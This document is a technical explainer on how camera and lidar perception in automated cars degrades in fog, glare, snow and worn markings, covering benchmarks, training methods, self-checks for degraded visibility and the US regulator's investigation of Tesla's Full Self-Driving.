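*LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version with five of the seven detectors. The 2026 paper repeats the figures for those five unchanged, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The 2024 paper also includes a simulated driving test of Apollo, software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo stopped the car in 6 of 8 altered scenes. Stopping is a milder failure than steering into a wall, but it can also cause a crash on a motorway.

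The driving tests with OpenPilot, Apollo and LMDrive show that errors can affect steering or braking. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen on a real journey. In the OpenPilot and LMDrive runs, the car started only 5 to 10 metres before the altered stretch, so any tracking had little data from unaltered road to use.

### Corruption in systems with several cameras

Many automated cars combine images from cameras around the vehicle into a map seen from above, called a bird's-eye view. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested 33 models that use this view. They applied eight effects at three severities to images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded with six cameras. The effects were brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, coarse colour, complete failure of some cameras,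 and randomly missing frames.

Most of these models detect vehicles, pedestrians and other objects rather than lanes. The main measure is the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines detection with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Xie and colleagues also calculate how much of its score a model keeps:

resilience rate = average score with the effect / score on unaltered images

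The smaller version of BEVerse scored 0.467 on unaltered images, ahead of DETR3D's 0.422. In darkness, BEVerse kept 13 per cent of its score and DETR3D kept 66 per cent, leaving them at about 0.06 and 0.28. A buyer who relied on the scores for unaltered images would have chosen the worse of the two for night driving. Across all the models, those that scored higher on unaltered images usually scored higher on altered ones too, but they didn't reliably keep a larger share of their original score.

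The size of an effect's change to the image is a poor predictor of how much it harms perception. Motion blur hardly changed the overall distribution of pixel values but caused large losses in performance, while brightness and fog changed the distribution considerably and caused the smallest losses.

The results also confirm two risks of sensor fusion. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, scored 0.714 on unaltered data. With darkened camera images it scored 0.679, slightly below the 0.693 of a version that used lidar alone, so adding the dark images made the estimate worse. When Xie and colleagues removed all lidar points except those in a 90-degree sector ahead, BEVFusion's score fell to 0.334, below the 0.412 of a version trained with cameras alone. The combined model had learned to depend on lidar and used the cameras poorly when most of the lidar data was missing.

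Newer benchmarks test such combinations more systematically. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) uses 13 combinations of camera and lidar faults to test models that build a detailed road map as the car drives.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Artificial effects are useful only if they predict what happens in real conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All the models were trained on the same collection of street scenes. The researchers scored them on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, and on ordinary images with the 15 ImageNet-C effects added at medium severity. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores rose and fell together, where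 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude that artificial effects are a reliable way to compare models. Their results support this for snow and, less strongly, for the overall average, but not for fog, where a correlation of 0.35 means that scores in artificial fog account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores in real fog. The night comparison was unlikely to succeed because the brightness effect in ImageNet-C makes images lighter.

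Even a perfect correlation would show only that the models keep the same ranking, and a car maker also needs to know how much performance they lose.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models, which classify ordinary photographs, and found that robustness to artificial effects often carried over little or not at all to natural changes in the data. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of artificial effects predict natural robustness much better than others. A short list of effects that matches conditions on the roads where a car will drive may therefore be more useful than a long one.

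The most direct comparison of simulated and real effects on lane detection comes from the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues. They drove a car with a camera along highways and city streets, then selected 1,400 images that showed the 14 effects. They tested LaneATT, the anchor-based detector by Tabelini and colleagues, on these images. Shadows lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points and road damage by 7.5, compared with 6.6 and 2.4 points in the simulator. Shadows caused the larger loss in both settings, but the losses on real images were two to three times as large.

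This comparison isn't exact, because the detector for the real images had trained on US highways and used a larger network, while the one in the simulator had trained on simulated roads. Zhang and colleagues also picked the real images by hand, which may have favoured striking examples. Still, the result is a reason not to treat simulated losses as estimates of real ones, even when the simulated images look realistic to people. In the same study, 100 participants rated the simulated images 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness, close to the 3.98 they gave real photographs.

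An average loss also hides how errors cluster. Suppose two detectors each lose 5 points of accuracy on a drive of 1,000 frames, recorded at 20 frames a second. Detector A misplaces 5 per cent of the points in every frame, mostly far ahead of the car, and fitting a smooth curve removes much of the error. Detector B is perfect in 950 frames but finds no lane lines in the other 50, which are consecutive, so a car moving at 108 kilometres an hour travels 75 metres without detecting a lane line. A more useful report would include the longest run of failed frames and the loss at the highest severity as well as the average.

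### Training on altered images

Data augmentation trains a model on altered images. Each time the program loads a training image, it may randomly add blur, darkness, noise or artificial snow, but it keeps the original label. The model learns to give the same answer with and without the effect, and nobody has to record or label new images.

Xie and colleagues trained five bird's-eye models with and without the effects from their benchmark. The table shows the detection scores for two of the models.

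| Condition | BEVFormer, ordinary training | BEVFormer, altered images added | PETR, ordinary training | PETR, altered images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.455 | 0.426 |
| Snow | 0.186 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.385 |
| Darkness | 0.252 | 0.364 | 0.231 | 0.371 |
| Motion blur | 0.270 | 0.403 | 0.249 | 0.400 |
| Failed cameras | 0.315 | 0.327 | 0.292 | 0.281 |
| Lost frames | 0.302 | 0.307 | 0.279 | 0.257 |

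BEVFormer's score in snow doubled, and its score on unaltered images did not noticeably fall. PETR improved in similar ways but lost 6 per cent of its score on unaltered images, which represent most of a car's driving. Neither model improved much when cameras failed or frames went missing, and PETR got slightly worse.

These gains make the models look more robust than they are, because the models trained on the same effects that the test used. Xie and colleagues say this defeats the benchmark's purpose of comparing models. They also ran a harder test, on real images, to check how realistic the artificial effects are. A detector trained on daytime images scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. Adding artificial effects to the training data raised the night score to 0.125, an improvement of 46 per cent, but this recovered only 13 per cent of the difference between day and night. In real rain,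 the score rose from 0.320 to 0.330, compared with 0.385 on dry roads.

Training on one effect may not help with another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 study by Vasiljevic and others where training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. *RESBev* (2026), which describes an add-on for bird's-eye models, tests this directly by separately evaluating effects that were absent from training.

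Augmentation can also target a detector's own mistakes. In the 2026 lane benchmark, Zhang and colleagues find images on which the detector scores below average and map which areas influenced its output. If an area with no lane line, such as a shadow, had a strong influence, or an area with one had little, the program cuts out that area and blends it into other training images. This raised accuracy on the altered scenes by an average of 4.2 points, compared with 1.2 for general methods such as changing colours or masking random patches. The targeted method was also 1 to 2 points better than the alternatives on several ordinary effects, including snow and blur, which suggests that the detector had not merely memorised the illusions.

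### Simulated weather and generated scenes

General effects such as blur only roughly imitate real weather. A more realistic method uses the distance to the object shown in each pixel to calculate how fog would change that pixel. In the fog experiment by Panwar and colleagues, training on such images fully restored the performance lost to fog at a visibility of 100 metres, but not at 50 metres.

Simulators render complete scenes with exact labels for every line, including lines under snow that no annotator could trace. Gamerdinger and colleagues used such labels for their snow-covered rural roads. Generative image models can redraw a recorded street as if it were night or raining, but they may also move, add or erase a lane line. If the original labels are kept, the detector then trains on incorrect labels.

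Zhang and colleagues measured how further training on simulated images affects a lane detector trained on real ones. After training on TuSimple's images of US highways, LaneATT had an F1 score of 96.8 per cent on TuSimple's test images but only 48.3 per cent on the altered simulator scenes. Further training on simulated images raised its simulator score to 62.9 per cent and lowered its score on the real highways to 95.4 per cent. When they started with CULane's images of Beijing streets instead, the further training raised the simulator score from 56.0 to 68.4 per cent and lowered the score on real streets from 76.7 to 76.1 per cent.

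Performance on real roads therefore fell only slightly, by between 0.5 and 1.4 points. The gain is harder to interpret because the simulated training images contained none of the 14 effects. The detector may have adapted to the simulator's roads and textures without learning to ignore shadows. Testing it on real shadows before and after the extra training would settle this.

The same team trained the detector on simulated images alone and tested it on real ones. It scored 91.6 per cent on TuSimple, about 5 points below the version trained on TuSimple itself. Adding 100 labelled real images raised the score to 94.2 per cent, closing half the gap. On CULane, the score rose from 69.3 to 74.0 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for training on CULane itself.

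### Adapting to new conditions without labels

Labelling images is slow and expensive, but a fleet of cars can easily record unlabelled ones in a new city or during the first snow of winter. Domain adaptation trains a model on these images together with the old labelled ones.

One approach, self-training, uses the existing detector to label the new images and keeps only the lines it detects with high confidence. The detector then trains on these labels, and the process repeats. Each round can add somewhat harder images. But if the detector detects a tar seam as a lane line with high confidence, the seam becomes a label, and training on it reinforces the mistake.

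The other approach tries to make the network's internal description of an image independent of the conditions. Networks turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, before they compute the lines. During training, the program minimises

total loss = lane error on labelled images + λ × difference between old and new features

where λ sets how much the second term counts. If the features of snowy and dry roads become alike, the part of the network that learned to find lines on dry roads can work on both. The danger is that the method also removes differences that matter. Suppose that the old images show motorways with four lines and the new ones show country roads with two. A network that makes their features match may start to report motorway lanes on country roads.

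Researchers have few lane datasets with which to test these methods. In their review of lane datasets, Gamerdinger and colleagues describe CARLANE, from 2022, as the only one that combines simulated and real images for this purpose. One of its three parts pairs 26,400 simulated images with 6,408 from TuSimple, and another uses a model vehicle on an indoor track. CARLANE therefore tests the change from simulated to real roads, not from dry roads to snow or from fresh paint to worn paint. LaneATT's improvement with 100 labelled images provides a baseline for comparison. If labelling 100 images closes half of the gap, a method without labels has to close more than half to justify the risk of training on its own mistakes.

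### Adapting while the car drives

Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use, with no labels and no return to the developer. The simplest form adjusts how the network scales its internal signals. Many networks subtract an average from each signal and divide by its usual spread:

scaled signal = (signal − mean) / standard deviation

Normally, the mean and standard deviation come from the training images. An adaptive system recalculates them from the images it has just recorded.

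To see why this can work in fog, suppose one signal responds to bright edges. On clear roads its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 4, and a lane line gives a value of 22, which scales to (22 − 10) / 4 = 3. Fog cuts all of the signal's values to a quarter, so the line now gives 5.5. With the stored mean and standard deviation, this scales to (5.5 − 10) / 4 = −1.1, and the network misses the line. With a new mean of 2.5 and a new standard deviation of 1, it scales to 3 again, and the rest of the network can work as before.

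The same calculation can also make the network detect a line where there is no paint. Suppose the signal on a bare road has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a crack gives a value of 3.5. The stored mean and standard deviation scale the crack to −1.6, which the network ignores, but the recalculated ones scale it to 3, the value of a real line. The adaptation assumes that the new road contains roughly the same mixture of things as the old ones, but a road with worn-out markings has less paint.

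More ambitious methods also adjust the model's weights to make its answers more confident. This helps if most answers are already right. If they are wrong, the adjustment raises confidence in the wrong answers, and the damage can last after the fog has cleared. Engineers can also no longer be sure that the model on the road is the one they tested. A cautious system would limit how far the model can change, keep the original version and return to it regularly.

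### Large pretrained vision models

Models trained on a very large and varied collection of images may depend less on the features of one dataset. Taori and colleagues found that larger, more diverse training data was the main thing that improved robustness to natural changes, although it was still far from closing the performance gap. Driving researchers can train such a model further for their own task.

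Xie and colleagues did this with CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions on the internet. They used it to replace the part of BEVDet, a bird's-eye model, that processes the images. CLIP's general knowledge of pictures was not enough to locate cars in three dimensions. When they kept CLIP fixed and trained only the part that reports objects, the model scored 0.222 on unaltered images, compared with 0.350 for the ordinary BEVDet.

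Training the reporting part first with CLIP fixed, then training both together, worked better. This prevents the untrained part from disrupting what CLIP has already learned.

| Model | Altered images in training | Unaltered | Darkness | Snow | Failed cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BEVDet | No | 0.350 | 0.141 | 0.097 | 0.231 |
| BEVDet with CLIP, two steps | No | 0.371 | 0.151 | 0.128 | 0.255 |
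| Ordinary BEVDet | Yes | 0.333 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.227 |
| BEVDet with CLIP, two steps | Yes | 0.367 | 0.292 | 0.317 | 0.251 |

CLIP improved every score in the table, but augmentation (training on altered images) helped far more in darkness and snow. Using both gave the best scores in those two conditions, while CLIP alone did slightly better than the combination on unaltered images and with failed cameras. Augmentation lowered the ordinary model's score on unaltered images, but adding CLIP more than made up for that loss.

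Pretraining can make a model more robust in some conditions and less robust in others. When Xie and colleagues started a larger version of BEVDet from a network that had already learned to detect objects in driving images, it kept 37 per cent of its score in darkness, compared with 29 per cent without this pretraining. In fog it kept only 55 per cent instead of 64, a loss that an average across conditions would hide. Its score on unaltered images also fell slightly.

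### Deliberately altered road surfaces

Researchers have also deliberately misled lane-centring software by adding patterns to the road surface that people would take for dirt or ordinary markings. Such attacks show how badly a system can fail, but they don't measure its robustness to wear. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to common effects as the average probability of a right answer over the conditions a model is likely to meet, and robustness to attacks as that probability under the worst small change an attacker could choose for that particular model. A road authority checking whether its markings are good enough needs the average, while a company protecting its cars from sabotage needs the worst case. Wear from traffic and frost doesn't target a model's weaknesses, so a model can handle it well and still fail under attack. Training against attacks doesn't guarantee resistance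 to wear either. In the 2024 lane study, a standard form of this training lowered accuracy on the altered scenes by 1.5 points, although Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against attacks also made classifiers more stable under small everyday changes.

### What training cannot restore

If two different roads produce identical images, a detector that sees only the image must give the same answer for both. Suppose that a lane line has worn away completely and that roadworks have shifted the lane by 60 centimetres in one out of every 200 such places, with no visible sign of the change. The detector's best strategy is to give the usual position every time, which is right in 99.5 per cent of these places but wrong at every shifted lane. More training images would improve the estimate of how common shifted lanes are, but they wouldn't show which lanes have moved.

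Partial loss also limits what training can achieve. In the earlier example of a worn line in dim light, the difference between line and road was 1.6 times the random variation of a pixel. If line and road are equally likely and the variation follows a bell curve, even the best rule for judging each pixel alone gets about 21 per cent of them wrong. A detector can do better by combining many pixels along the line, which training helps it learn to do. Once it uses all the evidence in the image, further training can't reduce the remaining errors.

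This explains why augmentation did so little for failed cameras in the tests by Xie and colleagues. At the highest severity, five of the six cameras deliver nothing, and an object that only those cameras could have recorded does not appear in the current images. Training can still help a model use the remaining input. In the same tests, hiding parts of the camera input during training raised PETR's score with failed cameras from 0.235 to 0.276. Overlapping views, earlier frames and knowledge of typical streets can all fill some gaps, but the result is partly a guess. When a model is trained to fill gaps well, its guesses look just like observations, so the car needs a separate way to detect when its cameras no longer show enough of the road.

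## How a vehicle detects that it cannot see well

Degradation detection is a system's own check for whether its sensors or perception have become unreliable. While the car is driving, the software has no record of the lane lines' actual positions, so it can't measure its errors directly. It infers them from signs such as a blurred image, conflicting sensor readings or a scene unlike the training data.

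### Checking image quality

A program can check the camera image for signs of poor visibility. Many saturated pixels suggest glare, weak fine edges suggest fog or blur, and a patch that stays the same while the car moves is probably dirt on the lens. Developers can also label recordings by condition, such as clear, fog, dust or glare, and train a classifier to output a score for each one.

These checks work best when a familiar effect covers much of the image. Glare that fills 2 per cent of the image may hide the only pedestrian on the road but barely change the score. A classifier trained without images of dust may give a dust cloud a low score. An empty road through snow can cause a false alarm because it has few edges even in clear air. A sharp image of a road with no paint left passes every quality check, although a lane detector cannot find any lines in it.

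Tests by Xie and colleagues showed that the size of a change to an image is a poor predictor of how much it harms perception. A check based on the overall distribution of pixel values would therefore often raise the alarm in the wrong conditions.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by labelling failures instead of weather. They run the lane detector on recordings with known line positions, mark the frames where it fails, and train the classifier to predict those failures. The classifier applies only to that version of the lane detector, so every update to the detector requires new testing and perhaps retraining of the classifier.

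### Comparing sensors

If a car has two sensors that measure the same thing, software can compare their results. For the position of a lane line, it can divide the difference by the uncertainty that the two sensors should have together:

z = |x_camera − x_lidar| / √(σ_camera² + σ_lidar²)

In the earlier example, the lidar detector misidentified a tar seam as the line, which put the two positions 60 centimetres apart. Each position has a stated uncertainty of 10 centimetres, giving a combined uncertainty of about 14 centimetres and a z of about 4.2. If both sensors were working as stated and their errors followed a bell curve, z would exceed 3 only about three times in 1,000, so a fault is far more likely than chance. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is at fault.

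Comparing the outputs of two sensors can reveal that a camera has rotated on its mount, which no image-quality check would detect. The comparison fails when both sensors make the same mistake. In fog, for instance, the camera and the lidar may both miss a vehicle and report a clear road.

The sensor fusion results of Xie and colleagues suggest how much a vehicle could gain by detecting that a sensor is impaired and switching to another. When most of the lidar points were missing, switching to the version trained with cameras alone would have raised the system's score by 23 per cent. With darkened camera images, switching to lidar alone would have raised it by only 2 per cent.

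A camera-only car has fewer independent measurements to compare. It can compare images from cameras with overlapping views, or check the motion it computes from the images against its wheel sensors. It can also compare successive frames, since a car 60 metres ahead can't vanish in a tenth of a second. But cameras facing the same low sun or dust cloud are likely to fail together.

### Why confidence can stay high when the answer is wrong

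The arithmetic behind a model's confidence score shows why it is an unreliable warning on unfamiliar images. A classifier first computes a raw score z for each category and then converts these scores into shares:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

Suppose a clear lane line produces raw scores of 4 for "lane line", 1 for "kerb" and 0 for "shadow". The softmax formula converts these scores into a confidence in "lane line" of 54.6/58.3, or 94 per cent. Now suppose a shiny strip of fresh tar triggers the same internal signals twice as strongly, which doubles the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0. The confidence rises to 99.7 per cent, although the answer is wrong. The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, and a strange input can make those differences very large.

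*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that a common type of neural network almost always becomes highly confident if an input moves far enough from the training data. The proof explains how overconfidence can arise, but it concerns inputs much more extreme than a foggy road, so it does not show how often overconfidence misleads a car.

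Developers can rescale the confidence scores so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. They need labelled images to do this, and the correction holds only for images similar to those. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on images altered with the effects from ImageNet-C. As the effects grew stronger, every method's estimates became less reliable, and rescaling on ordinary images did little to prevent this.

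The best method overall in the comparison was an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting values. On a clear road, five networks' estimates of a line's position might fall within 5 centimetres of one another. On a snowy road, the estimates might be spread over 1.2 metres, which is a strong warning even if each network's confidence is high. Five networks need about five times the computation of one, which is a serious drawback in a car.

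Ensembles miss errors that all the networks learned from the same data. Five lane detectors trained on the uniform roads of the snow simulation would probably all give the same wrong output on a road with a different layout.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Another approach ignores the model's answer and measures how unusual the input is. The network turns each image into features, and software compares them with the features of the training images:

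distance² = Σ ((f_i − m_i) / s_i)²

Here f_i is the value of feature i in the new image, and m_i and s_i are its mean and standard deviation in the training images. This simple version treats the features as unrelated. With 100 features, a typical training image has a squared distance of about 100. If roadworks push 20 of the features 4 standard deviations from their means, those 20 contribute 320, and the total rises to about 400.

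The method can therefore flag a sharp, well-lit image that an image-quality check would pass. It also flags harmless but unfamiliar objects, such as a strange billboard, and it can miss dangerous scenes that look ordinary. For example, a road with worn-out paint may not look unusual, because almost every training image shows bare asphalt between the dashes.

Some models directly estimate how probable an image is. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models then assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had been trained on. A low probability is therefore not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar image, at least in the models tested.

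These methods miss different failures, so using several of them catches more, but it also produces more false alarms. If four independent checks each give a false alarm in 2 per cent of clear minutes, at least one will do so in 7.8 per cent.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a fleet drives for 10,000 minutes and visibility is degraded in 1 per cent of them. A detector with a sensitivity of 95 per cent catches 95 of the 100 degraded minutes. If it also gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of the 9,900 clear minutes, it raises 198 false alarms. Only 95 of its 293 alarms, or about a third, are then real, because clear minutes are so much more common. Drivers would get more than one false alarm an hour, and many would learn to ignore the alarms.

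The maker can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the score above which the system gives an alarm. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 in clear minutes and 3.7 in degraded minutes, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. A threshold of about 2.05 then gives the figures above.

| Threshold | Degraded minutes caught | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
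|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99 | 1 | 661 | 13% |
| 2.05 | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| 2.5 | 88 | 12 | 61 | 59% |
| 3.0 | 76 | 24 | 13 | 85% |

The two curves overlap, so any threshold that flags fewer clear minutes also flags fewer degraded ones. Raising the threshold from 2.05 to 3.0 removes 93 per cent of the false alarms but makes misses almost five times as common. To reduce both errors, engineers have to move the curves further apart. If a better detector gave degraded minutes a mean score of 5, a threshold of 3.0 would miss only about 2 of them, and the number of false alarms would stay at 13.

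A maker can also require the score to stay high for a while before the system gives an alarm, which filters out brief disturbances such as the shadow of a bridge. But the alarm then comes later, and a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels 61 metres during a two-second delay.

### How far the car travels before the driver takes over

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control at 70 miles an hour (about 113 kilometres an hour). The median was about four and a half seconds when they had been watching the road and about six seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels 138 metres in the first median time and 183 metres in the second.

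The requests in this experiment weren't urgent, and drivers usually react faster in an emergency. But besides taking hold of the wheel, a driver has to work out what is happening, which may be difficult in fog or glare.

Suppose a dust cloud comes into view 150 metres ahead. The system needs 1 second to recognise it and half a second to alert the driver, who takes control 4.5 seconds after the alert. By then the car has travelled 183 metres, the last 33 of them inside the cloud with nobody in full control. If the system slowed the car as soon as it recognised the cloud, both it and the driver would have more time.

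### The US investigation of Tesla

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) provides the most detailed public account of how degradation detection can fail in production cars. NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another involved an injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

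At that stage, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under this wording, the case centres on the self-check rather than on perception in general.

NHTSA traces Tesla's degradation detection to a software update in mid-2021, when the company began to drop radar. Tesla filed its report on the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an improved version of the system the next day. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the improved version "may have affected" three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified by then, if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented those three, and the analysis implies that Tesla saw no likely benefit in the other six.

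The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its internal data and labels prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed PE24031 and moved the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It wrote that the available data "raise concerns" about the detection system, both as first deployed and as later updated. These concerns are not a finding of a defect. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail.

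### What the regulator asked in July 2026

In its letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear, such as airborne particles or light sources that prevent it from classifying objects or the road ahead. The agency notes that wipers and headlights can deal with ordinary rain and darkness.

Several requests in NHTSA's letter to Tesla concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks what thresholds the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" updates use, how large their training sets are and how many examples show fog, glare or dust. It also asks for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and asks whether Tesla changed the thresholds when it introduced direct photon counting. The questions suggest that both updates are classifiers, but the letter doesn't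 explain how they work.

NHTSA also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether it increased misses. Drivers notice unnecessary braking at once but don't notice a missed warning until something is in the way, so a company that relies on complaints will receive much more evidence of false alarms than of misses.

NHTSA also asks how long the system takes after fog or dust comes into view to recognise the condition, alert the driver and disengage, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. For each crash, the agency wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. It also asks for Tesla's monthly mileage with FSD since July 2024. These totals could be used to calculate an overall crash rate, but not a rate for fog or glare, because NHTSA did not ask Tesla to break down the miles by visibility.

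Tesla had already submitted an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA writes that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision alone, and requests related emails, meeting notes and test records. The letter doesn't reveal the document's contents, so the dispute over camera-only driving can't be settled from its title.

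### Alerts the driver may not notice

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. Drivers notice a silent alert only if they look at the screen, and a driver dazzled by low sun may be looking at the road or shielding their eyes. But if many alerts were false, drivers would soon have started to ignore a red alert with a chime. Without the error counts, nobody outside Tesla can judge whether the change was a reasonable compromise.

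NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. It therefore also asks about 15 examples of public statements, videos and advertising by Tesla and Elon Musk. Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a claim that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. But Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the system requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

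For each example, the agency asks whether the statement matches how the system performs in testing or use, and whether it implies that the system can do more than it can. The agency doesn't answer these questions. Still, a driver who believes the system works in all conditions has little reason to watch for a yellow symbol.

Tesla also monitors drivers with a camera in the cabin. According to Tesla's owner's manual, cited by Digital Trends (2026), this monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are especially likely to wear sunglasses when the sun is low, so the monitoring can be unavailable when glare impairs the outside cameras.

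Tesla changed this monitoring in FSD version 15, which it began to release to a small group of customers in November 2026. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises in its release notes that the monitoring will work more often with hats and sunglasses and will be less strict in the driving profiles for higher speeds. Tesla also mentions better speed handling in bad weather but gives no measurements for it.

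### The case since August 2026

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, and that the agency agreed the next day. These eight, now due on 23 September, included the requests about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false alarms. Answers about the two vision failsafe updates and the change of the alert's colour and sound were still due on 12 August.

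A timeline Digital Trends published in October shows no recall resulting from EA26002, the visibility case, and no closure of it. The timeline does list a December 2023 recall of about 2 million Teslas over weak safeguards against misuse of Autopilot. Tesla delivered that remedy as a software update, and NHTSA opened another inquiry four months later because cars with the update were still crashing. If EA26002 also ends in a recall, a high installation rate will show that cars received the new software, but not that it works.

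### Slowing, handing over and stopping

Once a car has detected degraded perception, the safest first response is usually to slow down. It should be able to stop within the distance it can see:

visible distance ≥ v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the system's reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second and moderate braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car that can detect obstacles 100 metres ahead can drive at up to 95 kilometres an hour. At 50 metres the limit is 65, and at 25 metres it is 44. A slippery road lowers all three figures. The relevant distance is the one at which the car's own software detects an obstacle, which may be shorter than the one at which a person could see it.

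Slowing down also carries a risk, because drivers behind may not expect it and may be equally blinded. Slowing gradually with hazard lights on is safer than braking hard, but the vehicle must detect early that it cannot see well.

In driver assistance, the next step is to hand over to the driver, who should already be watching. A good design alerts the driver clearly and keeps steering as well as it can until the driver responds. Simply switching off is a poor way to hand over, because it removes steering support when the driver is least prepared.

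At Level 3, the driver may be doing something else and needs more time to take over. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to automated lane-keeping systems, generally requires the car to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins to stop by itself. It may begin sooner if there is a severe fault. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared during this stop.

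At 110 kilometres an hour, those 10 seconds cover 306 metres, and stopping takes another 117. The system must therefore steer for more than 400 metres after it detects that its perception is unreliable. If it slows by 2 metres per second squared during the 10 seconds, the total falls to about 220 metres. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, that is still more than twice the visible distance, so the car needs another source of information about the lane, such as a second sensor, a map or at least a partly working camera.

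A Level 4 car can't rely on a driver, so it has to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop in which a crash is less likely than if it continued. The best place to stop is a car park, an exit or a hard shoulder, but to get there the car has to find a safe path out of its lane, which is hard with impaired sensors. Stopping in the lane is technically easier but often more dangerous.

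Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes in two fatal crashes in the United States. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped from its reports, so there is no public evidence that poor visibility was the cause. In fog, a stationary car would be even harder for approaching drivers to see.

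### The operational design domain and ISO 21448

The set of conditions a self-driving system is designed for is called its operational design domain. Defining this domain helps only if the car can tell when it is about to leave those conditions. The car can easily check the road type or speed limit on a map, but fog is harder to check because the car has to measure it with the sensors that the fog is impairing.

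Vague limits make this even harder. A guide for emergency services describes Tesla's driverless Cybercab as operating in moderate rain, fog or snow, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. Researchers don't agree on what counts as moderate fog, as the fog studies' different labels showed. A limit such as "visibility of at least 150 metres" would let engineers test whether the car stops operating in time. Operators can also use weather forecasts to act before the car reaches the limit, as Waymo did when it paused its service before heavy rain.

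ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, gives manufacturers a method for finding the limits of a vehicle's perception. It calls a circumstance that leads to unsafe behaviour a triggering condition. Low sun, for example, can be a triggering condition for a camera with too little dynamic range. The manufacturer has to identify these conditions, estimate the risk, and then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable.

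The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Engineers can test the known hazardous scenarios directly. They also need long road trials, varied simulations and continued monitoring after sale, which should reveal hazards they don't yet know about. Tesla's incomplete crash labels matter because a manufacturer can't learn reliably from crashes in poor visibility if it can't identify them.

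ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone because the system usually works. It sets no minimum visibility or maximum miss rate, so manufacturers must choose and justify their own criteria. They have to follow the standard only where a law, an approval authority or a contract requires it.

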